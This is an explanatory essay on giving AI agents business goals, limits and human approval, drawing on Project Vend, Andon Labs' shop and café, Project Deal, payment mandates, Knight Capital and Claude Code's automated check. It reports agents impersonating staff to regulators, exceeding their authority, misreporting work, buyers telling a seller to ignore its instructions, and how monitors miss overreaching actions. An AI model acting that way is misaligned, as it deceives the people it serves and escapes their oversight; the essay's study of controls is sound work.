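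Claudius lost money. When a customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. Its steepest loss came from selling tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. Employees persuaded it to give them discount codes and free goods. After one of them pointed out that almost all its customers were employees, it announced an end to the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The stated goal was clear enough, and a profit-maximising agent would have avoided all these mistakes. Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests, in which case the vendor's goal of helpfulness had displaced the shop's goal of profit.

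Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, revised instructions and better tools. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic found that one of the most effective changes was making Claudius follow a procedure, checking prices and delivery times before it made an offer.

Anthropic also added an AI chief executive that set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue from a sale. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses, and Anthropic thought the shop might have become profitable despite the chief executive. Nobody can say how much the new wording contributed, because so much changed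 at once and employees were getting bored with asking for discounts.

Other incidents in the second phase fit the theory of incomplete goals better. Claudius and its chief executive were ready to agree a price in advance for onions to be delivered in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. An instruction to generate profits leaves out these laws, just as it leaves out the ban on fixing prices with competitors.

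Andon Labs has since tried larger businesses. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, and told it to run a San Francisco shop and manage its two human employees. The lease costs $7,500 a month. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) described many candles and no price tags. In August the agent decided to fire an employee, according to Barmann's *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee* (2026). But the staff's legal employer is Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). By September the shop had no customers and was losing money fast, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which relayed a report by the news site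 SFGate.

The founders told Observer that they were more interested in what the agent could and could not handle than in retail margins, so the shop may still serve their purpose even if it fails as a business.

Andon Labs gave fuller instructions to Mona, an agent that runs its Stockholm café using Google's Gemini. According to the Associated Press's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026), the team told Mona to try to make a profit, be friendly and easygoing, work out the details itself, and ask for new tools if it needed them. Mona obtained permits, found suppliers and advertised for staff. It also ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for the tiny café, and often messaged the baristas outside working hours, which is frowned upon in Sweden. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* added that Mona had impersonated two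 employees in emails to city regulators.

Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches, according to an Andon Labs post that Willison (2026) quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. The canned tomatoes solved the measurable problem, waste, but didn't give customers what they wanted from a fresh sandwich. Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, which looks more like ignorance of the kitchen than a gap in the goal.

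Even the café's results depend on the measure. The PYMNTS headline about booming business was based on sales of 44,000 kronor, or about $4,659, in two weeks. The Associated Press reported sales of more than $5,700 since mid-April. It also reported that less than $5,000 remained of a budget of over $21,000, and that much of the budget had gone on one-time setup costs. With only one shop and one café, in different cities and on different models, we can't tell what other instructions would have achieved.

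### How much the wording matters

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closer to an answer. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, their prices, and how they wanted their agents to bargain. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then traded with one another on a company message board without human intervention. In the version of the market whose deals people carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

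Some employees had told their agents to bargain in a friendly way, and others had told them to start with very low offers. These instructions made no statistically significant difference to whether items sold or what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but they had set asking prices about $26 higher on average, which accounted for nearly all of the gap.

The choice of model made a clearer difference. In two of the four versions of the market, Anthropic randomly gave some people its smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. People hardly noticed the difference, giving deals by the two models average scores of 4.06 and 4.05 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

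The result about wording is weaker than the result about models, because people chose their own instructions and a sample of 69 could easily miss a modest effect. Anthropic also sells the stronger model. It notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that prompting strategies do affect how well agents perform. The agents did not ignore their instructions. One employee asked for the style of an unlucky, exasperated cowboy and got it in every negotiation Anthropic published. The prices people named seem to have influenced the outcome more than the attitude they asked for, though people may have asked higher prices for better goods. This gives the grocery managers a modest reason to write "at least four days of shelf life" instead of "care about freshness".

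### Whether capable models can fill the gaps

A capable model may not need such a long list, because it can work out much of what people mean. It has probably read enough about shops to infer that customers dislike brown lettuce. Not every omission is therefore a disaster, and fewer should cause problems as models improve. But some of what the goal omits is information that only the principal has. One agent in Project Deal inferred an employee's tastes accurately, but bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The interview had lasted less than ten minutes and evidently had not covered what he owned.

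In other cases, as with the gluten-free bread, the principal has not decided what she wants, so there is no intention for the agent to discover, and its guess becomes the chain's policy.

Recent evidence suggests that people who delegate work to agents still run into many such gaps. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for cases where an agent did a task in a way its user had not expected, excluding cases where the agent lacked the ability to do the task. They found 4,367 posts describing such failures and sorted them into 23 categories, including exceeding the agent's authority, misreporting what it had done, and using up resources without making progress. The posts cannot show how common the failures are, because people post about unusual experiences and most of the users were programmers.

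Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users about the failures. Users thought the most severe failures were also the hardest to notice. These are opinions, and people can only report failures they eventually noticed, so the worst ones may be missing from the study. Mittal and colleagues also cite work by Pochampally and colleagues on "delegation regret", which found that users often regretted letting an agent act when it overstepped its authority, even if they rated the result a success. An agent that guesses well most of the time may leave fewer gaps, but users will have less practice at spotting them.

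### Drafting, trying out and revising the grocery goal

Before they write anything, the managers could ask the people who know the stores how they would raise the margin if nothing else counted. A produce clerk might suggest selling older lettuce, and a buyer might suggest paying the small dairy 90 days late. The managers would then decide whether each suggestion calls for a line in the goal, a firm rule or a separate measurement. After that, their one-line instruction might become:

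> Earn a margin of at least 30% on fresh food over each four-week period, without losing regular customers. Lettuce should reach the shelf with at least four days of life left. Treat each hour that a basic item is out of stock as costing $40. Before every order, check the stock, the deliveries already on their way and whether the store's chiller works. If these aims conflict in a way this goal does not settle, ask the fresh-food manager.

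Like λ in monetary policy, the $40 sets how much of one aim the agents should give up for another. The managers can debate and change a figure more easily than an adjective. The required checks draw on the experience of Project Vend, and would have stopped the cream order for the store with the broken chiller. Spending caps and similar limits should also be built into the ordering software, since an agent may misread or ignore a written instruction.

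The managers can first run the new goal on last November's data without placing real orders, and look for absurd orders like the pumpkins. Next they can try it in some stores while others keep the old goal. They should choose the stores at random, use the same model in both groups and change only the wording of the goal, so that they can tell what effect the wording had.

Small trials reveal little about rare mistakes. Each store places about 50 orders a day, and one order in 1,000 is seriously wrong. Ten stores would therefore make about 14 serious mistakes in four weeks. If ten other stores with the new goal made seven, the difference could easily be luck. With 50 stores in each group, the managers would expect about 70 mistakes under the old goal, and a fall to 35 would be hard to explain by chance.

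Once the goal is in use in every store, someone who is not responsible for the margin should keep measuring what the goal leaves out. Once a week, this person could buy lettuce from a few stores, count how many days it lasts, and ask the store managers which deliveries made no sense. The baristas in Stockholm put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame", which is an easy way to collect the same information. If shelf life falls quickly while the margin rises, the managers should revise the goal that week, even if the next review is two months away.

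## Setting limits and stops inside a firm

A goal ranks the actions open to an agent, while a rule removes some of them. A grocery agent told to treat each hour without a basic item as costing $40 may leave a shelf empty for an hour to save $50, but it may not exceed a $5,000 cap on a single order, however much it would save. Rules can therefore limit the damage when managers write the wrong goal. If managers carelessly revised the goal to prevent empty shelves at any cost, the agents would overbuy everything, but only up to the caps.

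This works only if the ordering software enforces the caps. A cap written only in the agent's instructions can fail, for example if a supplier's messages persuade the agent to make an exception.

### Rules inside and outside the prompt

*Organizational Control Layer* (Shi, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of enforcing a policy on an AI seller in simulated haggling. The seller had a private minimum price of $90 and faced 50 AI buyers instructed to misbehave. Some invented family crises to push the price down, while others fished for bank details or told the seller to ignore its previous instructions. Without controls, the seller broke a rule in 94% of negotiations (47 of 50). With the policy written into its prompt, it did so in 98% (49 of 50), a difference that could easily be chance. When a separate program checked each proposed action before it took effect, no violations got through.

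The program could approve an action, revise it, block it or refer it to a higher authority. With blocking alone, only 60% of negotiations ended in a deal that broke no rules. That share rose to 94% when the program also repaired bad proposals, for example by raising an $85 offer to $90.

Even with repairs, control lowered the seller's average reward, which is its profit less a small charge for each round of haggling. In a separate run using GPT-5.4, the average fell from 26.95 to 18.39. Shi and colleagues say such shifts occur partly because the controlled seller loses gains that the uncontrolled seller should never have made. But they also found that the uncontrolled seller did slightly better in markets where the two sides' limits left little room for a deal.

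The absence of violations is less impressive than it sounds, because the study counted violations of the same kinds of rule that the program enforced. The study also covers only one type of bargaining, and none of its buyers tried to exploit the repairs. A buyer who worked out the repair rule might push every price down to exactly $90.

The grocery chain would face the same choice if an agent ordered 400 cases of yoghurt for a store with a limit of 60. Refusing the order might leave the store without yoghurt, while cutting it to 60 would fill the shelf. But if the agent's stock data are wrong, the store may need no yoghurt, and an order for 60 cases will look normal to anyone reading the log. So the software should count how often it cuts orders and alert someone when the number jumps.

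### Kinds of limit

The most basic limit is a list of permitted actions. A list of approved suppliers protects the chain better than a list of banned ones, because a fraudulent supplier that nobody has heard of won't be on either list, so only the approved list blocks it. The approved list has to include enough suppliers for the chain to keep buying dairy products when two dairies are on strike.

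A firm whose agents place orders needs a cap on their combined spending per hour as well as a cap on each order. With only a $5,000 cap on each order, the agents could still spend $50 million a day by placing 10,000 orders, and an agent that cannot place one $20,000 order could place four $5,000 orders instead. The hourly cap should count orders as soon as the agents place them, because invoices may arrive days later.

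The firm can require approval for some actions, such as ordering ten times the usual number of pumpkins, though this helps only if the approver pays attention. It can also set permissions to expire. If the managers raise the caps for Christmas, the higher caps should lapse automatically in January.

When one agent passes work to another, it should not be able to pass on more authority than it has. An agent with $2,000 to spend on vegetables may give a freight agent $300 for delivery, but not $3,000 or permission to buy meat. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) proposes an internet standard for checking this. Whoever receives a request could verify, without contacting a central server, that each step carried no more authority than the one before. OAuth, a common system for giving software limited access to accounts, already has a token exchange that can record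 who passed authority to whom. But Asor points out that this record is purely informational and does not stop authority from growing along a longer chain.

Checking each step separately is not enough if the agents share a budget. An agent authorized to spend $2,000 could authorize five others to spend $2,000 each. None of them would have more authority than the first agent, but together they could spend $10,000. Someone has to keep a running total for all of them.

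Limits on authority also don't prevent misunderstandings. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, apply Barnard's zone of indifference to chains of agents. If each agent carries out any request that breaks no hard rule, the second and third can act on a small misreading by the first without questioning it. The researchers want agents to question ambiguous requests or ask a person, even when the request is technically allowed.

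### Limits that travel with a payment

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets a firm show a seller what it has authorised, which the firm's own software cannot do. It uses mandates, digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so the checks must run in deterministic code rather than a language model.

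If the buyer is present, she sees the final basket and signs for it. If she is absent, the process has more steps:

1. The agent drafts a mandate stating the buyer's limits, and a trusted screen, which may not itself use a language model, shows it to her.
2. She approves the mandate, which also names the agent's cryptographic key, so that no other agent can use it.
3. The agent later assembles a purchase and signs it with that key.
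4. The seller checks the basket against the limits on what the agent may buy.
5. The company supplying the payment credentials, and the card network where one is involved, check the payment against the limits on spending.

The limits in AP2's *Payment Mandate* include approved payees, a range for each payment, a total budget, how often the agent may pay and between which dates. A manager at a grocery chain could authorise payments to three dairies, each of at most $2,000, up to a total of $20,000 by Friday. The verifier would reject a $2,400 payment immediately. Enforcing the total is harder because the verifier has to keep a record of every earlier payment. The agent shares only the details that each check needs, so a dairy need not learn which rivals the chain has approved. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, and the mandate in its worked example lasts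 one hour.

A mandate proves what the buyer approved, but the agent drafts it. If the agent has misunderstood her and she signs without reading, the mandate proves that she approved something she didn't intend. The dairies' mandate would also allow the cream order for the store with the broken chiller, since the payee and the amount are both acceptable. The current version of AP2 does not cover one agent passing a mandate to another.

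These schemes are still new. In April 2026, Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure logins. According to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026), members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group developing it. Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a related scheme it built with Google. The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent* describes it as a tamper-resistant record of the buyer's instructions that buyers, merchants and card issuers can consult in a dispute.

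In June, Mastercard (2026) launched Agent Pay for Machines, which lets a firm set what its agents may buy and how much they may spend, and enforces those limits at the point of payment. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* reports a completed pilot of the product in Singapore and a separate live purchase of a cup of coffee by a consumer's agent. Visa announced in November that it was extending its own testing programme to merchants and payment companies, with more than 140 participants. The two networks are also working with Ant International on common ways to identify agents, according to Biometric Update's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*. Most of what is known about how well these schemes work comes from the companies promoting them.

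### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Securities firms have more experience with such limits. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. Brokers whose systems send orders to an exchange must have controls that stop an order before it reaches the exchange if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, appears to have the wrong price or size, or looks like a duplicate. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. The European Union's counterpart for algorithmic trading, RTS 6, covers pre-trade limits and kill functions, which let a firm cancel its outstanding orders at once. Exchanges can separately halt trading across a whole market.

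Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, was already subject to the market access rule when its software failed on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied. Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. An older function, Power Peg, had done the same, stopping once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In July 2012, Knight installed new software that reused the switch for turning Power Peg on.

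| When | What happened | What the SEC found missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Knight moves the code that told Power Peg when an order was full | A test of whether Power Peg still worked |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician fails to copy the new software to one of eight servers | A second person to check the installation |
| 8:01 a.m., 1 August | The system starts sending staff emails that mention a Power Peg error, 97 of them before trading opens | A procedure for treating these emails as alerts |
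| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens, and the eighth server sends orders without stopping | A comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it |
| At the open | Senior staff see positions piling up in an account with a $2 million limit | An automatic link between limits and orders |
| Over the next 45 minutes | Staff look for the fault while trading continues, and remove the new software from the seven working servers, which then run Power Peg too | Instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system |
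| About 10:15 a.m. | The orders stop | |

By then 212 customer orders had turned into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight had made net purchases of $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and net sales of $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost over $460 million and later paid $12 million to settle with the SEC. SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

On average, the unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second. If the $2 million limit had been able to block orders, it might have stopped the router almost immediately. Instead, Knight relied on a person to notice problems on a monitoring screen, which did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight knew how to build automatic stops, because some strategies in one of its trading groups already had them.

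Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that desk's system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. In its compliance review, it had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The grocery managers could easily make the same mistake by testing the cap on each order without checking what happens if the ordering software sends every order twice.

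### Calculating the exposure

The managers can calculate in advance how much a runaway system could spend:

maximum exposure = rate cap × (time to notice + time to stop).

Suppose a grocery chain caps its agents' spending at $150,000 an hour, and people need 90 minutes to notice a fault and another 30 to stop the agents. The agents could spend up to $300,000 in those two hours. The actual loss should usually be smaller, because most unwanted groceries are worth something. Knight Capital had no effective cap and lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so even stopping within five minutes would have cost it about $50 million.

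The result depends on how the software measures an hour. If the cap resets at the start of each clock hour, a fault that lasts from 9:59 to 11:59 falls in three clock hours and could cost $450,000. Applying the cap to any 60 consecutive minutes limits the loss from the same fault to $300,000.

The chain normally spends about $104,000 an hour if its orders are spread evenly over the day, so it cannot lower the cap much without blocking ordinary purchases. But it can add narrower caps. If it normally spends $2,000 an hour on pumpkins in November, a separate hourly cap of $3,000 would limit the pumpkin exposure to $6,000 over two hours. Faster detection, with a check every 15 minutes and five minutes to stop, would reduce the overall exposure to $50,000.

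The formula covers money spent, so it does not limit how many customers could fall ill from spoiled yoghurt. It also does little to limit losses from slow faults. Agents that order 2% too much of everything waste $50,000 a day and never come near the cap. If nobody notices for 30 days, the loss is $1.5 million, five times the maximum for a two-hour runaway.

### Being able to afford a stop

The time it takes to stop the agents includes the time a manager spends deciding whether to stop them. Suppose she suspects a fault that could cost $150,000 if she waits another hour. While the chain still employs enough buyers to take over, stopping the agents might cost $20,000 in lost sales and overtime. She should then stop them if she thinks a fault is at least 13% likely, since $20,000 is about 13% of $150,000. After the buyers have left, stopping might cost $200,000. Waiting another hour is then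 cheaper even if she is certain there is a fault, and the same will be true an hour later.

As a firm comes to depend on agents to place its orders, switching them off becomes more disruptive, so managers have less and less reason to do it even though they still can. If people had to place 10,000 orders a day at three minutes each, the work would take 500 hours a day, or more than 60 full-time buyers. Staff also lose the skill to place orders themselves, and suppliers may come to accept orders only in the agents' format.

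Managers can limit the disruption from a stop by keeping it small. If the software can halt orders for one product or one store, a manager can block a suspicious pumpkin order without interrupting the milk supply of 200 stores. For a wider stop, a simple program could repeat last week's orders for basic goods. This would waste some food but cost far less than having no deliveries. Knight's staff made the fault worse by improvising, which suggests writing down beforehand who may stop what. Managers should also rehearse the stop.

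A firm also needs to know which stop it controls. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes revoking an agent's authority from shutting it down, and notes that a customer may hold the first power and a vendor the second. If the vendor's helpline is closed on a Sunday, the firm can still cancel the agents' payment credentials, which leaves the software running but unable to pay.

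Neither step cancels an order that a supplier has already accepted. The chain needs a reversal window for that, a period during which it can cancel without paying for the goods. Tomašev and colleagues argue that tasks with irreversible effects need tighter control than reversible ones, and a window can make some orders reversible. With a 90-minute window and a two-hour delay, the chain can cancel everything except the first half hour's orders, which cuts its exposure from $300,000 to $75,000. A two-hour window would remove the exposure, apart from any cancellation fees. Suppliers may charge more for the longer window, and urgent orders may have to go without one.

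Fallback suppliers help when the problem lies with a supplier or with the agents' connection to it. A second dairy is more likely to be ready in an emergency if it already gets regular business. If the chain spends $50,000 a day on dairy products and gives a tenth of that to a backup charging 4% more, it pays an extra $200 a day. The backup must also be on the list of approved suppliers and covered by a current payment mandate, or the chain's own controls will block emergency orders to it.

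## Having people approve decisions before they take effect

Spending caps would not stop the cream order for the store with the broken chiller, but a person who had to approve each order before it was placed might. At two minutes each, however, reviewing 10,000 orders a day would take about 333 hours, a full day's work for 42 people. Placing the orders by hand would take only about 20 more people than that.

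If the chain employs five reviewers instead, each must review 2,000 orders in eight hours, which leaves 14.4 seconds per order. That is enough time to notice an order for ten times the usual number of pumpkins, but not to find out whether a chiller works.

The job would be dull even with 42 reviewers. Each would see 240 orders a day and come across a seriously wrong one about every four days. A reviewer who approved everything without looking would be right 99.9% of the time. Under these conditions people are prone to approval fatigue, paying less attention as they approve one request after another. They are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes even when other information contradicts it, which can occur as easily at the start of the day as at the end.

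### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask most users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Since most commands are harmless, that figure alone does not show that users were careless, so Anthropic tested what people do when a command is clearly dangerous.

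Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automated check, which uses an AI model to judge each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The automated check did equally well throughout.

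Fatigue can explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but most testers missed the command even when fresh. Some may not have understood it, and others may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm.

Anthropic's figures also show that the testers would have added little to the automated check. They refused only six commands that it allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), versus 89.0% for the check alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so they did worst where a second opinion would have been most useful. People who know that software is also checking might look even less carefully.

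There are good reasons to be cautious about these figures. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits commercially when agents run for longer without interruption. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and a developer whose customer records are at risk may read more closely. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

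Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, does give a false alarm rate for an earlier version of the check, which blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions that Claude took for the company's employees. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. A user who reviews actions carefully has an advantage here because she knows best what she meant. Anthropic said the check should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems, and in August it still advised users to review major changes to such systems themselves.

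Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, agreed in a blog post that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them safe. He noted that the check had missed 11% of the commands and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that it stops attackers from hijacking the agent.

Having something at stake may do little to stop people from accepting an AI's mistakes. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered hard questions after seeing deliberately wrong hints from an AI. Their accuracy fell to about a third of the level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. However, an experimenter's penalty is a much weaker threat than losing one's own database.

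Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check, Claude took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. But users chose their own settings, and those who approve by hand may be doing riskier work. The harm ratings also came from an AI model. In August, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Claude Code now returns to manual approval only after the check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

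### Why people reject plans more often than steps

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests to take a single action. This seems to support the view that people can keep control of the goals while machines handle the steps.

But a rejection rate depends on how much there is to reject. A perfect reviewer at the grocery chain would refuse only 0.1% of orders. Users have more to correct in a plan, because it is often the first sign of how an agent has understood their request. They may also reject a good plan because they prefer another approach or have thought of something to add. Once they have approved a plan, they have less to disagree with in the steps that follow. The 39% therefore shows that many users read plans and have opinions about them, but not how often they would notice a bad one.

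Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial that comes closer to measuring who controls the larger choices. In the trial, 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand an advice programme for its members. They had to decide how to measure productivity, which comparison to make, which farms to cover and how to weight the data. Each decision had two reasonable options, and Anthropic randomly set each analyst's agent to favour one. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, the agents had to argue for that option without distorting the data, and to give way if the evidence went against it.

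The analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. So, on average, an agent's support for an option made an analyst 72 percentage points more likely to choose it than if the agent had backed the other one. Analysts who had stated a preference before the agent made its case switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% of the analysts reused the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15% said where the arguments came from.

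Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports that about half of those who answered a closing questionnaire thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. The agents had influenced these people about as much as they had influenced everyone else. If people cannot tell when an agent has swayed them, asking a manager whether a decision was really hers will not establish whether it was.

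The agents had less influence on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured something else. The gap could be chance: TecnoAndroid reports a one-sided *p*-value of 0.069 for the study's main model, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. According to Obozrevatel, the researchers think the influence was weaker because the analysts had calculated results by then and could compare them with a set threshold, a 3% to 4% increase in productivity. A threshold written down in advance may have given them something to rely on besides the agent, although the agent had already influenced the choices behind their calculations.

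This doesn't show that the analysts chose badly, since both options were always defensible. Anthropic had deliberately made the agents take sides, and the trial covered a single task. A persuasive human colleague might have had just as much influence, but would not be advising thousands of other firms at the same time, as one vendor's model can.

Reviewers are not always so easily led. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes security analysts whose AI assistant drafted reports on suspicious computer activity. Analysts who deleted its recommendation still kept a median of 94% of its draft, almost as much as those who accepted the recommendation, so they were using its research without adopting its judgement. When the assistant called an alert uncertain, analysts tended to decide for themselves, and they closed 26 of these 40 alerts as harmless. The agents in the farming trial, by contrast,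 had instructions to argue for one side. The grocery managers could therefore ask their agent for the best case for and against dropping the small dairy, and have it withhold a recommendation until they have discussed both.

### What experienced users do instead

People who use an agent a lot tend to stop approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's instruction and Claude's next stop), compared with 5% for newer users.

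Anthropic infers that experienced users move from approving each action to supervising the agent. Users who approve every action can object beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and that manual approval was the default for newcomers. People who found the agent unreliable may also have quit long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group.

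Interrupting works well in programming because developers can test code before they release it and usually restore an earlier version. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public programming interface were irreversible, and nearly half of all actions were in software engineering. But a grocery supervisor who interrupts an agent after the truck has left still has to pay for the pumpkins. Anthropic argues that governments should not require people to approve every action and should focus instead on whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. This is sensible for reversible actions, but much less so for the few irreversible ones.

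### Hiring and insurance claims

Hiring is more like the farming trial than like coding, because a recruiter often chooses among several acceptable candidates. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates, with or without advice from a simulated AI system. Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the system favoured candidates of a particular race, participants favoured them too, in up to 90% of cases. These were online participants rather than recruiters filling real jobs, but if a company had relied on them to correct a biased system, most of the bias would have remained in the decisions they approved.

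Approval can also fail because the organisation gains from a quick answer. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on a system at the American health insurer Cigna that flagged claims whose treatment did not match the insurer's list of approved diagnoses. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. According to ProPublica, they rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Cigna disputed the account and said that the system sped up payment for routine procedures.

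By ProPublica's figures, doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each of 300,000 denials, or 100 hours in total. Two minutes on each would have taken 10,000 hours. If the figures are right, the doctors had formal authority over every claim but almost no real authority, because even a rested, conscientious doctor cannot read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds.

### Whether a required approver makes things worse

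Cases like this led Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, to argue that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people usually cannot do what these policies expect. They defer to bad advice and override good advice. The policies therefore create a false sense of security and help governments justify systems they should not use. The policies also shift blame from the officials and vendors who chose a system to the front-line worker who failed to correct it.

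More recent evidence mostly supports Green's claim about what people can do. PYMNTS's *AI and Humans* describes a review by Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers of more than 100 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The losses were in decision-making, while collaboration on creating content did better. Adding a human approver to a good system can therefore make its decisions worse.

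Green would instead require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works. The public would then get a say. Given the results of the planted-command study, a policy that relied on people approving every command unaided would have trouble meeting this standard.

Taking people out can be worse than leaving them in, as happened with Robodebt, and this is one objection to Green's argument. However, the officers whom that scheme replaced had investigated cases themselves instead of approving a finished result. Green's criticism is stronger against an approver who sees only what the machine has prepared than against someone who still does part of the investigation.

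Johann Laux, a legal scholar, replied in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) that governments can plan for unreliable overseers. Democracies already do this with officials, for example by limiting their terms, requiring them to give reasons and letting courts review their decisions. On this view, evidence that single reviewers fail is a reason to oversee the reviewers too. Overseeing them costs more, and it helps little if the reviewers and their overseers all see the same misleading summary.

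Another response is to involve people at a point where they have more influence. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give the example of an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If the head approves every reply, she might as well not have the secretary. If she looks only at overall patterns, she may discover too late that it has revealed unpublished work to a journalist. They propose that she write down in advance the rules and values it should follow and when it must ask her. Afterwards she would review its actions and reasons, and revise the instructions.

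The grocery managers' written goal and caps already do some of this. Setting rules in advance does not fully answer Green's objection, because a person can approve a page of rules as thoughtlessly as a single command. Baum and colleagues themselves discuss the risk that advance rules create an illusion of control. But the managers write rules so rarely that they can spend an afternoon on them, whereas they would have 14 seconds for each order.

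### When approval works

Approval is most likely to work when people have few decisions to make. The grocery chain could let software examine all 10,000 orders and send only the suspicious ones to a person. How many that would be depends on how cautious the software is. Anthropic's check, as the company described it in March, has a fast first stage that errs towards blocking and a slower second stage that re-examines whatever the first one flags. If a grocery check had the same error rates as Anthropic measured, the chain could expect these results each day:

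| | Bad orders caught, out of 10 | Good orders held up | Review time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 9.3 | 849 | 29 hours |
| Both stages | 8.3 | 40 | 1.6 hours |

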